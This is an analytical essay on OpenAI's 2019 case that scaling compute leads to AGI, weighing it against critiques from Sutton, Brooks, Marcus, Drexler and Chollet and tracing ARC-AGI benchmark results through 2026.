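# Compute scaling as a route to general AI: the 2019 argument for one very large research and engineering effort

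## The 2019 argument and the terms it uses

Compute scaling is the strategy of improving artificial intelligence mainly by training systems with more computing power. On 22 July 2019 the research company OpenAI proposed this strategy as a route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chairman and chief technology officer, announced in a post for OpenAI (2019) that Microsoft was investing $1 billion in the company. Together they would build a hardware and software platform "which will scale to AGI" within Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Brockman wrote that OpenAI had "a hard technical path" ahead, which required "a unified software engineering and AI research effort of massive computational scale".

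Microsoft (2019) listed the terms on the same day. The companies would develop supercomputing technology together, OpenAI would move its work to Azure, and Microsoft would become OpenAI's preferred partner for selling the results. Kahn (2019), in *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands*, got more details from Brockman. Microsoft owned a "significant but not majority" stake in OpenAI's new for-profit company and had a right, not yet used, to a seat on the parent nonprofit's board. OpenAI could refuse to license any particular technology.

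### What OpenAI meant by AGI

How much compute AGI needs depends on what counts as AGI, and OpenAI has used several definitions. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which compares the system with ordinary workers, one kind of work at a time. In Brockman's July 2019 post, an AGI would master a field of study "to the world-expert level", and would master more fields than any one person. OpenAI's *About* page defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans".

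The partnership with Microsoft required a more concrete definition of AGI, because Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI reached it. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how this clause changed. According to documents reported by the news site The Information, a 2023 agreement said OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. In April 2026 they agreed on payments that no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, which Willison interprets as the end of the clause.

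Brockman told reporters at the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 that he believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The model came from the company's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 chips. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reported him as saying that AGI had arrived bit by bit, though he had once expected a single big moment. He also called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", as quoted by Siegler. That description makes it hard to judge whether a prediction of AGI has come true, so an assessment of the 2019 argument depends on which of the earlier definitions the reader applies.

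### Neural networks, training and compute

A neural network is a large formula that turns one list of numbers into another. The input might be the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and the output a score for each of a thousand possible labels. The network computes the output through layers of simple units, and a "deep" network has many of these layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed rule (such as replacing a negative total with zero) and passes the result to the next layer. The weights are the network's parameters, and researchers usually measure a network's size by counting them.

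The network's parameters start at random values, and a computation called a training run adjusts them. The training program feeds in examples, compares the network's output with the right answer, and works out which small change to each parameter would reduce the error. It makes all those changes at once and repeats the cycle, often millions of times. The measure of error is called the loss. Researchers care most about the loss on data the network has not seen, since a network can do well on its training examples by memorising them.

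A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, was one. For such a model the loss has an exact form:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

Here N is the number of pieces of text in the test, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.30. At one in five the loss is 1.61, and a model that is always certain and right has a loss of zero.

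In reinforcement learning, a program acts and receives a reward or a penalty, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. The program has no right answers to copy. OpenAI used this method for OpenAI Five, a system that plays the team video game Dota 2. In June 2018, Brockman told two subcommittees of the US House of Representatives that OpenAI Five played 180 years' worth of games against itself every day (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). OpenAI Five therefore used compute to produce its training data as well as to process it.

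Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a model. The usual unit is the FLOP, which Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable artificial intelligence systems, by domain* (2025) defines as a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of floating-point numbers (the format in which computers store decimals). For large amounts, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018) uses the petaflop/s-day, the total number of operations performed in one day at 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 8.64 × 10¹⁹.

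AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012 that Ilya Sutskever helped to build before he cofounded OpenAI, shows how the counting works. Training went through 1.2 million images 90 times. Each image took about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps. Each step counts as two operations, and working out the corrections to the parameters brings the total to about three times the cost of the prediction alone:

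1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations

That is between 0.005 and 0.006 petaflop/s-days. An estimate from the hardware gives 0.0058, based on two graphics chips (GPUs, which do many calculations in parallel) running for five to six days at a third of their top speed.

Besides compute, the two other inputs that matter are data and algorithms. "Algorithms" here means the design of the network and the procedure for training it. Algorithmic progress means improving these methods so that the same performance takes less compute.

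### The argument in five steps

The following case for a massive effort is assembled from Brockman's post, testimony and interviews. He never laid it out as a numbered argument.

1. One general method, the deep neural network, has produced a major advance every year since 2012.
2. The method gives better results when it gets more compute.
3. The compute in a single training run can still grow by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).
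4. The amount that AGI needs may lie within that range.
5. Using so much compute takes research and engineering together, in one organisation and on one platform.

If all five hold, an organisation that wants to build AGI should raise a lot of money and spend much of it on computers.

The yearly advances on Brockman's list were image recognition (2012), simple video games (2013), machine translation (2014), complex board games (2015), speech synthesis (2016), image generation (2017), robotic control (2018) and writing text (2019). He credited them all to "innovative applications of deep neural networks coupled with increasing computational power". These are two causes, and a list of successes doesn't show how much each contributed. Brockman also conceded that each system still took a lot of manual engineering for its task, so these systems fell short of a general method that needs only more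 compute.

In 2019, the claim that results improve with compute rested mostly on experience. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* says that more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance" within many current domains, but that it sometimes only exposes the shortcomings of the algorithms. Neither that analysis nor Brockman's post offered a scaling law, a fitted formula for how loss falls as parameters, data or compute grow, so "better" could mean either steady or shrinking gains.

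According to OpenAI, the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. The hardware for those runs cost a few million dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI saw room for further growth. Brockman told Congress to expect substantial yearly increases for at least five more years.

The argument then depends on whether AGI lies within the range, and this step had the least support. Brockman told the Financial Times, in a report that also ran as The Irish Times' *Microsoft invests $1bn in effort to replicate human brain*, that OpenAI was "testing a hypothesis" that people could train a network about the size of the human brain to be an AGI. He thought such a network was "five orders of magnitude" away. Given how valuable its backers thought AGI would be, the hypothesis could be worth a billion dollars to test even if it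 was improbable. But if this step fails and the others hold, the massive effort will keep producing better AI without ever producing AGI.

### Three meanings of "compute is the bottleneck"

A bottleneck is the input whose shortage most limits progress, so adding more of the other inputs helps little. People who call compute the bottleneck may mean any of three things. Let P(C, A) be the best performance achievable with an amount of compute C and algorithms A.

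- **Sufficient:** with the algorithms of 2019, more compute is enough. P(C, A₂₀₁₉) reaches the level of AGI for some C that a project could afford.
- **Necessary:** without more compute, no algorithm that people are likely to find will do. P(C₂₀₁₉, A) stays below the level of AGI for every such A.
- **Best use of the next dollar:** at present amounts, a dollar spent on compute raises P by more than a dollar spent on better algorithms.

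None of these claims implies another. Compute could be necessary and still be a poor purchase this year, if ideas are scarcer than chips and chips are getting cheaper. It could also be the best purchase this year and later reach a limit that only a new idea can remove. Different evidence also bears on each claim. For example, a small system that matched people on all kinds of tasks would refute the claim of necessity but not the claim of sufficiency.

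OpenAI's leaders mostly argued that large-scale compute was necessary for AGI, a view they reached within about eighteen months. The evidence comes from emails that OpenAI (2024) published to defend itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a cofounder and early donor. (A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026).) In February 2016 Sutskever wrote to Musk that "we lack key ideas", and that big clusters of computers helped but were less important. By July 2017 he was writing that "Fast enough computers are a necessary ingredient", and that slow computers might explain every past failure to build AGI. He compared AI researchers to physicists whose particle accelerator is too small to reveal how the universe works, however clever they are.

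Sutskever still thought new ideas were needed. The same email lists several that were missing, including ways for a system to carry knowledge from one task to another, to be curious, to find underlying causes and to cope with unfamiliar situations. He argued that researchers would find the right algorithms, as they had before, if they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in seven to ten days. On this argument, compute is indirectly sufficient as well as necessary, because it makes discovering the missing ideas a matter of time. He based the argument on a pattern in past breakthroughs. His other forecasts in the email give little confidence in his timing. For example, he expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

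### What Brockman conceded

Brockman's statements from the period are more guarded than the sentence about massive scale. He told Congress in June 2018 that "data and compute are rapidly becoming less significant bottlenecks on AI progress". Thirteen months later he announced a billion-dollar deal to get more compute. The two can be reconciled, because his reason in 2018 was that compute had been growing so fast that the lack of it held researchers back less each year, and such growth lasts only while somebody pays for it. Even so, if data and compute were ceasing to be the constraint, that left algorithms, the third item on his list, which fits poorly with the view that the next dollar should be spent on computers.

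He also declined to say whether compute would be enough. He said the coming growth in compute, with near-term improvements in algorithms, might produce AGI, or the field might have to wait for a breakthrough in algorithms or hardware. "We don't know the answer to this question yet," he testified, and he thought it unwise to be confident either way. He told VentureBeat the same week that the field's methods so far were simple ideas, that nobody had yet reached their limits, and that researchers were therefore "in a bit of a fog".

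Greg Brockman gave the fullest account of his view in a spring 2019 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast. He said deep learning had three properties that he considered essential to general intelligence: generality (a few tools solve many problems), competence (they beat the older specialised methods) and scalability (they improve with more compute and data). But he thought there were still "missing ideas", above all about reasoning. Fridman asked whether reasoning might emerge if OpenAI made GPT-2 much larger. Brockman thought it was unlikely to emerge "in the full fledged way".

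His explanation was that GPT-2 does a fixed amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, however hard the question, whereas a person can get a better answer by thinking longer. The model therefore lacked a way to vary how much compute it uses on an answer, and enlarging the network does not supply one. He said the remedy might be as small as letting the model write out a whole sequence of thoughts and keeping only the end, or it might take many ideas and decades. He and Sutskever were setting up a team to work on it.

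Fridman also raised "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Rich Sutton argued that general methods that use computation win in the long run. Brockman did not think that compute is all that matters, as many readers had taken the essay to mean. He said that algorithmic ideas had been very important, and that a project to build AGI had to push both scale and human ingenuity as far as they would go. When asked about the future of deep learning, he answered "ideas plus scale".

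On this evidence, Brockman rejected the claim that more compute would be enough with existing algorithms, at least for language models. His talk of "testing a hypothesis" a few months later comes closer to that claim, but a network the size of a brain could still use a new design or training procedure. He consistently held that compute was necessary and that the ideas worth having were ones that improve as compute grows.

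### One method, one platform, one organisation

"Unified", like "bottleneck", can mean several things. In Brockman's sentence, it refers to combining software engineering with AI research. The wider argument also involves three other kinds of unity: a single general method for every task, a single computing platform, and a single organisation that does the work.

The yearly advances are, at most, evidence for relying on a single method, and critics attacked that reliance. Kristian Hammond, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, told the Financial Times that AGI "is not going to be a single box", and that any group with a single view of how cognition works would fail. His objection would apply equally to a thousand small laboratories that all used deep learning.

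The same advances do not support the argument for a single organisation. In a January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman noted where the field's breakthroughs had come from. The advance in image recognition was Sutskever's work as a graduate student. Those in simple video games and speech synthesis came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, those in translation from Google itself, and those in image generation from the chipmaker Nvidia. Only the last two items on the 2019 list, the robot hand and GPT-2, were OpenAI's. One method had spread through many organisations, which had made progress by reading one another's papers.

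The case for gathering the work in one place therefore had to rest on a new development, which Sutskever described to Musk in June 2017. A large cluster had once let its owner run more experiments, which gave little advantage. Recently engineers had learned to use hundreds of GPUs for one experiment and run it a hundred times faster, so the smallest cluster that could keep a laboratory competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100. The chips in such a run must communicate closely and constantly, so the run has to happen on one connected system, and someone has to write the software that coordinates it. Brockman told Fridman that OpenAI's projects began with a few people and a small idea, and ended with 10 or 15 engineers and researchers working together to run it at very large scale.

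This is a good reason for one platform per training run. It is a weaker reason for one platform per company, and it does not show that a field should have only one such company. Brockman had a separate argument, based on safety, for bringing AGI projects together. He told Congress that companies, and he hoped governments, would need to come "under one roof in some form" before anyone built such a powerful system.

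### The argument as a case for investment

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. Musk had wanted it to announce $1 billion in funding commitments, and press reports, including Kahn's, later described a $1 billion endowment. OpenAI has since said that it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. Microsoft's investment was roughly seven times that total. Kahn pointed out that rival laboratories inside large technology companies also had an advantage because many belonged to firms with their own cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computers.

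In March 2019, four months before the Microsoft deal, OpenAI created a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, to raise money from investors (OpenAI, 2019). It said that the most dramatic AI systems used the most computational power "in addition to algorithmic innovations", and that it would have to invest billions of dollars in cloud computing, talented people and supercomputers. The first investors could earn up to 100 times their stake, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. In TechCrunch's example, an investor who put in $10 million would reach the cap at $1 billion in returns. OpenAI did not disclose Microsoft's cap.

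OpenAI expected to need more than the $1 billion from Microsoft. At a conference in October 2019, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it would "probably" need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019, *OpenAI Will Need More Capital Than Any Non-Profit Has Ever Raised*). Altman said that Microsoft had invested cash, not Azure credits. But OpenAI was to run its projects exclusively on Azure, so a good part of the cash would return to Microsoft as payment for computers.

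An argument that puts compute first suits a company in this position, because investors can find out what computers will cost and when they will arrive, which no one can tell them about a missing idea. In 2017 Sutskever told Musk that there was reason to think AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. Microsoft also had a reason to invest whether or not scaling led to AGI, which was to defend itself against Google. GeekWire reported that in June 2019 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, and its chief financial officer, Amy Hood, asked the board to approve the investment, and that Scott warned that Google had used its own training infrastructure to pull ahead.

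OpenAI's need for money is a reason to discount the enthusiasm, though it does not make the argument wrong. The private emails have the same problem, because Sutskever was writing to the organisation's largest donor and asking, among other things, for an increase from 600 GPUs to 5,000. For the same reason, the admissions in them deserve extra weight. In the email that asked for the GPUs, for example, Sutskever also told Musk that OpenAI was "now bottlenecked by number of smart people trying out ideas".

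## The argument from the history of AI research, and its critics

Brockman's list of yearly successes went back only to 2012. Rich Sutton, who helped found reinforcement learning, drew a similar conclusion from 70 years of AI research. In *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), he wrote that general methods that use computation had proved the most effective, "and by a large margin". He called the lesson bitter because researchers had wanted to succeed by putting their own understanding of a subject into their programs.

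### Four cases and a mechanism

In each of Sutton's cases, programs that relied on search or learning outperformed programs built on human knowledge. A search program tries many possible lines of play and compares where they lead.

In chess, most researchers had tried to give programs a human understanding of the game, but IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with a massive, deep search. Go followed the same course about twenty years later. Researchers first used knowledge of the game to avoid searching, and succeeded only when they applied search at scale and let programs learn to judge positions by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, programs that contained facts about words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to statistical programs that did much more computation. Deep learning later relied even more on computation.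 In computer vision, neural networks that learn their own features replaced hand-written procedures for finding edges and simple shapes.

Sutton's explanation concerns how researchers plan. Over the few years of a typical project, the compute they can afford hardly changes, so building in knowledge is one of the only ways to get better results. Over a slightly longer period compute becomes far cheaper, and a method that can use it overtakes the program full of human knowledge. Sutton gives no formula, but simple arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose hand-built knowledge is worth as much as multiplying a program's compute by k, and the compute that a dollar buys doubles every two years. A general method without that knowledge catches up after

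t = 2 × log₂ k years

A tenfold advantage lasts less than seven years, and a thousandfold advantage lasts about twenty. This assumes that the general method keeps improving with more compute and that k stays the same.

Sutton also thought that building knowledge into programs does harm. It takes time away from work on general methods, and it complicates programs in ways that leave them less able to use extra compute. He concluded that researchers should stop writing their ideas about space, objects or other agents into programs, because the world is too complex to describe that way, and should instead build methods that can discover such things. He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

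### What the four cases support

The essay supports preferring methods that improve as compute grows, which is close to the second step of the OpenAI argument. It does not show that the methods of 2019 were good enough. Sutton wanted AI agents "that can discover like we can", but did not say how much remained to be invented before anyone could build them, or how much compute would produce AGI.

Sutton's mechanism also doesn't require one large organisation. The growth in compute he described comes from falling prices, which help everyone, including a university laboratory that waits a few years. OpenAI planned to get more compute by spending more money. With prices halving every two years, a company that spends 100 times as much as its rivals gets today what they could afford in about thirteen years. That may be worth paying for because of the value of being early, which Sutton didn't discuss.

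Sutton also chose four fields in which general methods had worked best and left out those in which they hadn't. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen pointed out that nobody uses deep learning to build an operating system or a pocket calculator, and that better algorithms have contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large numbers. A defender of Sutton could reply that these are not AI problems. Nielsen answers that this defines AI as whatever human understanding handles badly, which guarantees Sutton's conclusion.

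Even the evidence from chess is mixed. Deep Blue examined roughly 200 million positions a second, but it judged them by about 8,000 features, many drawn from expert knowledge of chess. Its builders thought that one of these, a rule about rooks placed behind certain pawns, had been critical in the second game of the 1997 match. DeepMind's AlphaZero later learned chess from the rules alone and surpassed human players, but Nielsen guesses that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Sutton's claim that general methods "ultimately" win is therefore little help in choosing a method for the next five or ten years, which is the kind of choice OpenAI was making.

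### Human design and the supply of data

Six days after Sutton's essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that the successes Sutton admired had all needed a lot of human ingenuity, which had only moved elsewhere. His main example was the convolutional network, the kind behind the image-recognition advance of 2012. Engineers designed such networks to apply the same small detector at every position in a picture, so they do not have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. Brooks thought that making a network learn this property would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

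A 2020 experiment at Google came close to testing the dispute between Sutton and Brooks directly. Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into small squares and let a network with very little built-in knowledge of images learn how the squares relate. The network did slightly worse than convolutional networks of similar size after training on about 1.3 million pictures, but better after training on 300 million. Brooks was right that learning such knowledge takes much more data and compute than building it in, but a designer with enough of both can leave it out, as Sutton argued.

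Brooks made the same complaint about data and network design. A network trained for self-driving cars had mistaken a stop sign with pieces of tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Brooks argued that engineers who fix this by collecting and labelling millions more pictures are still putting in human knowledge. The best answer is that some human work is reusable. A rule about rooks helps only in chess, while a better network design or training procedure can help with thousands of tasks. Sutton wanted researchers to look for such general methods. Brooks's objection does refute the stronger view that researchers need only buy computers.

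Brooks also wanted researchers to count everything a solution consumes, including human effort, money and electricity. He noted that a self-driving car's computers needed about 2,500 watts, while a human brain runs on 20, and that some computer architects expected the doubling time for compute on a single chip to grow from one year to twenty. He also thought that research only very large companies could afford was not a sustainable way to make progress. Large companies have since continued to fund such research, at scales up to OpenAI's run on more than 100,000 chips, though the expense has limited it to a few organizations, as he feared.

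In April 2019, Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, posted a reply titled *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* He argued that no system can generalise from examples without some assumptions, known as inductive bias, and that the need for human assumptions depends on how much data there is. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) states the general rule that a model needs a stronger inductive bias the smaller its training sample and the harder the problem.

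Games are an unusually good case for Sutton's argument because a program can generate as many games of Go as it has compute for, and the rules decide every result exactly. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) says that self-play can substitute computation for data, but only where competition between programs produces the right kind of experience. Extra compute can't make up for missing data in fields without an accurate simulator. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that in health care, robotics and driving, data are hard to collect and such a simulator may be impossible to build.

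Nielsen cites harder cases from physics. He quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in the theory of subatomic particles are close to hopeless for ordinary deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the known symmetries. Cranmer suspects that learning without those symmetries takes exponentially more data and compute. If so, k in the formula above grows with the size of the problem, and cheaper chips may not close the gap soon enough to be useful.

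Both sides cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as evidence. Nottingham, in *the bitter lesson six years on*, credits compute and scale with replacing forty years of hand-crafted methods, but concedes that AlphaFold depended on a large, standardised public collection of protein structures that biologists had built over decades. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind, also quoted by Nielsen, lists protein folding among the successes of combining learning with knowledge of the field. For models of atoms and molecules more generally, *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026) still lists the choice between more physics and more scale as unsettled.

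### Do language models follow the lesson?

Many people take large language models as the clearest proof of the bitter lesson, but Sutton has doubts. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025, he called it "an interesting question" whether they are an example of the lesson. He said that they use massive computation and improve with more of it, up to the limits of the internet, but that they are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they are trained on text that people wrote. He wondered whether they would run out of such data and be replaced by systems that learn from their own experience.

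Anna Rogers (2026) argues in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* that readers of Sutton's essay considered the knowledge researchers write into programs but overlooked the knowledge in the training data. In her view, people have to write that data, and its quality depends on their reasons for writing. Text produced by another language model also depends on people, because that model learned from them too. On her account, scaling has increased the field's reliance on human knowledge.

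Her argument is convincing for facts about the world, for taste and for anything that changes with society. It is weaker where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt a mathematical proof or a piece of software many times, and a checking program can reward the attempts that work. As with self-play in Go, this lets a developer use compute to generate new training experience without new human text. Rogers reports that Ilya Sutskever thinks such training takes more knowledge engineering than learning from text, since people still have to choose and build the exercises. Language models therefore fit Sutton's lesson best in subjects where answers can be checked easily and reliably, and their original training on human writing was not a pure example of it.

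Because training depends on text, compute cannot be the only bottleneck in the OpenAI argument. If the useful text runs out, a larger training run needs either another source of data or a method that learns more from each example.

### Common sense and models of the world

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, was already making a related argument before Sutton's essay. In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2018) denied that DeepMind's Go programs had started from a blank slate. Their designers had built in a procedure for searching possible moves, and learning would not have been enough without it. He thought the programs showed "the power of building in the right stuff to begin with".

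Sutton could accept much of this, because search is one of his two general methods. Marcus also complained that programmers had to supply the rules of each new game because the programs could not learn them. DeepMind removed that limitation with MuZero, which learned its own model of how each game works. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), MuZero also did 20% less computation than AlphaZero for each position it searched. The improvement came from a better design, which supports Brooks and Marcus on the value of human ideas, even though those ideas made the system more general.

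After the Microsoft investment, Marcus criticized OpenAI's plan, telling Kahn (2020), in *Inside big tech's quest for human-level A.I.*, that there was no evidence that larger neural networks would suddenly show common sense or conceptual thinking, and that to expect it was "to ascribe to deep learning the quality of magic". He said OpenAI had failed to show that its systems could build representations of the world, which he considered necessary for general intelligence. Kahn described a wider split between researchers who thought deep learning alone would be enough and those who wanted to combine it with other methods, such as logical rules.

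Marcus was right that nobody had such evidence in 2020, since a trend in scores on familiar tasks does not show that a new ability will appear. His forecast has held up less well. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), an analysis by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs a well-known reasoning test, describes how OpenAI's September 2026 model played puzzle games it had not seen before. The model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules, invented a shorthand for tracking the state of play, and used these notes to plan its moves.

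Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the result "extraordinarily vindicating", since he had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. He had expected that builders would have to design such models into a system. OpenAI has disclosed little about how Astra works, as Marcus complained, so whether it did this is unknown. The result could be due to a much larger network, a new training method or special machinery. Astra's behaviour refutes the view that systems descended from GPT-2 can't represent an unfamiliar world, at least in games, but it doesn't show that size alone was the cause.

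### One system or many

Kristian Hammond's "single box" objection extends this doubt to whole systems. Progress since 2019 has weakened the objection. One family of neural networks now writes prose and software, proves theorems and plays unfamiliar games. Most people expected far less from one method.

A version of Hammond's point still applies to how engineers use these networks. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest system in which several agents write and test small programs in separate workspaces while another agent inspects and revises their answers. The agents keep notes in files, including rules they have confirmed and ideas they have ruled out. The system has many parts, but they all rely on the same language model for reasoning.

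Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed the idea of many parts into a full alternative to AGI. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he started from the observation that AI research and development consists of separate tasks, which developers can automate one at a time. As they do, building a new AI service for any given purpose becomes cheaper and faster. Society would eventually have a service for almost everything, including creating new services. Drexler argued that this collection would amount to general intelligence, with no need for a single agent that could do everything.

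Drexler shows that general ability does not logically require one giant system, and he seems right to emphasize automating research. But he underestimated how many tasks a single model would handle. Developers no longer need separate networks for translation, summaries and programming, because a large language model handles all three. Training such a model once and adapting it often costs less than starting again for each task. Companies sell and combine these models as services, so Drexler's account fits the market better than the underlying technology. Compute could still matter a great deal on his view, since each service may need a lot of it, but there would be no reason to expect one particular training run to produce AGI.

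### Intelligence as efficient learning

Some critics thought the whole debate relied on the wrong measure. Katherine Bailey (2019), in *The Wrong Classroom*, joined the exchange between Sutton and Brooks a few days after it began. According to KDnuggets' summary, she argued that researchers chose chess because playing it well seemed to show intelligence, not because they wanted superhuman chess programs for their own sake, and that many then mistook performance at the game for the goal.

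François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, turned this complaint into a definition. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he separated skill, which is how well a system does a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Leaving out the weights he gives to different tasks, his formula is:

intelligence = average over tasks of [difficulty of generalising ÷ (priors + experience)]

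"Priors" are what the system knows before it starts, and "experience" is what it goes through while learning the task. A system that becomes highly skilled by practising on every likely situation scores low, because it has had a huge amount of experience and has little need to generalise. By this measure, a developer can use data and compute to increase a system's skill without making it more intelligent.

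Go illustrates Chollet's point. According to *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016), AlphaGo learned from 160,000 expert games and then played 30 million more against itself. Human players need far fewer games, and they can adjust if the board has holes or a different shape. Language models also need much more data than people do. *Headroom for AI development* estimates that a small model trained on 10 trillion pieces of text had used about 10,000 times as much language as a person does, and was still weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4.

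There are two good replies to Chollet. The first is that employers usually care much more about whether a system can do a job than how many examples it needed, so skill gained from extensive training counts under the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Chollet can answer that jobs keep changing and that a worker has to cope with situations nobody prepared for. The second reply, which is more damaging, is that if a developer can use an enormous training run to produce a system that then learns new tasks quickly, compute has produced the ability that Chollet calls intelligence. His argument doesn't rule that out, and he published a test that could help settle whether this is possible.

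### How Chollet's test fared

The test is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require little more than basic ideas about objects, counting and shape. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorised answers don't help.

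At first the results supported Chollet. The winner of a 2020 public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. In December 2024 Chollet reported that OpenAI's language models had improved only from 0% with GPT-3 in 2020 to 5% with GPT-4o in 2024, although developers had greatly scaled up their models in between. He then announced that a preview of OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, had scored 75.7%. With 172 times as much compute for its answers, it reached 87.5%.

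The jump is evidence for what Brockman had called "ideas plus scale". Larger models that answered immediately had made almost no progress. The new models could spend more compute on a hard question, an ability Brockman had said in 2019 that GPT-2 lacked. Extra compute then did help, though using 172 times as much raised the score by only about 12 points.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, introduced a harder set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2, in 2025. In May of that year, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3% on it. ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026 and replaced the puzzles with small games that have no instructions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, explains that the first two versions tested reasoning about fixed puzzles, while the third tests exploration, planning, memory and the ability to work out a goal.

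ARC-AGI-3's scoring follows Chollet's idea of efficiency. For each level a player completes, the scorer divides a human baseline number of actions by the number the player took and squares the result (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the baseline is 20 actions and an AI system takes 40, its efficiency is one half and it scores 25% for the level. A player that tries everything at random will therefore score very low even if it eventually wins. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored under 1% when the test came out.

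| Version | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20%, contest winner, 2020 | 90.5%, GPT-5.2 Pro, at $11.64 a puzzle (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026)) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 3%, o3, May 2025 | 91.25%, contest winner, December 2026 (Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 62.7%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (ARC Prize) |
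| ARC-AGI-3 (2026), adapted setup | 99.9%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 (ARC Prize) | 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, late 2026 (Faisal) |

The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 differ in what the model can remember. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories so that they fit. OpenAI had noticed the effect of this difference in July, when it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a famous old problem in mathematics, did badly at simple games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the remedy, which was to preserve the reasoning and turn on the condensing. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the standard setup.

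Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credited Astra's near-perfect result to the surrounding software (the "harness"). The software clearly accounts for the last 37 points. But Astra also reached 62.7% with the standard setup, six months after the best models had scored under 1%, and the adapted setup gave it no hints about the games. The adapted setup let Astra keep its memory between moves, as human players do, so it is the fairer comparison with people. The standard setup is better for comparing companies' models because each model works under the same conditions. GPT-6.2 Astra still scored about 30 points lower on the standard setup.

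Astra also used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is the best evidence so far that developers can get efficient learning from an expensive training run. The result does not meet Chollet's 2019 definition, because the action count starts when the game does and excludes the model's training. Developers may also have practised for the test. Rogers notes that they now choose training data to raise scores on particular benchmarks, and the next game is less new to a system that has played thousands of similar ones. Marcus called the success impressive but not proof of AGI, and expected many failures on open-ended real-world tasks.

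Still, each version of the test has lasted less time than the last: about five years for the first, under two for the second, and six months for the third with the adapted setup. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can, and uses each new version to look for the remaining gap. That is a reasonable research method, but it means that success on any one version can't establish AGI. It also means that Chollet's objection to scaling weakens each time a gap closes soon after he and his colleagues identify it.

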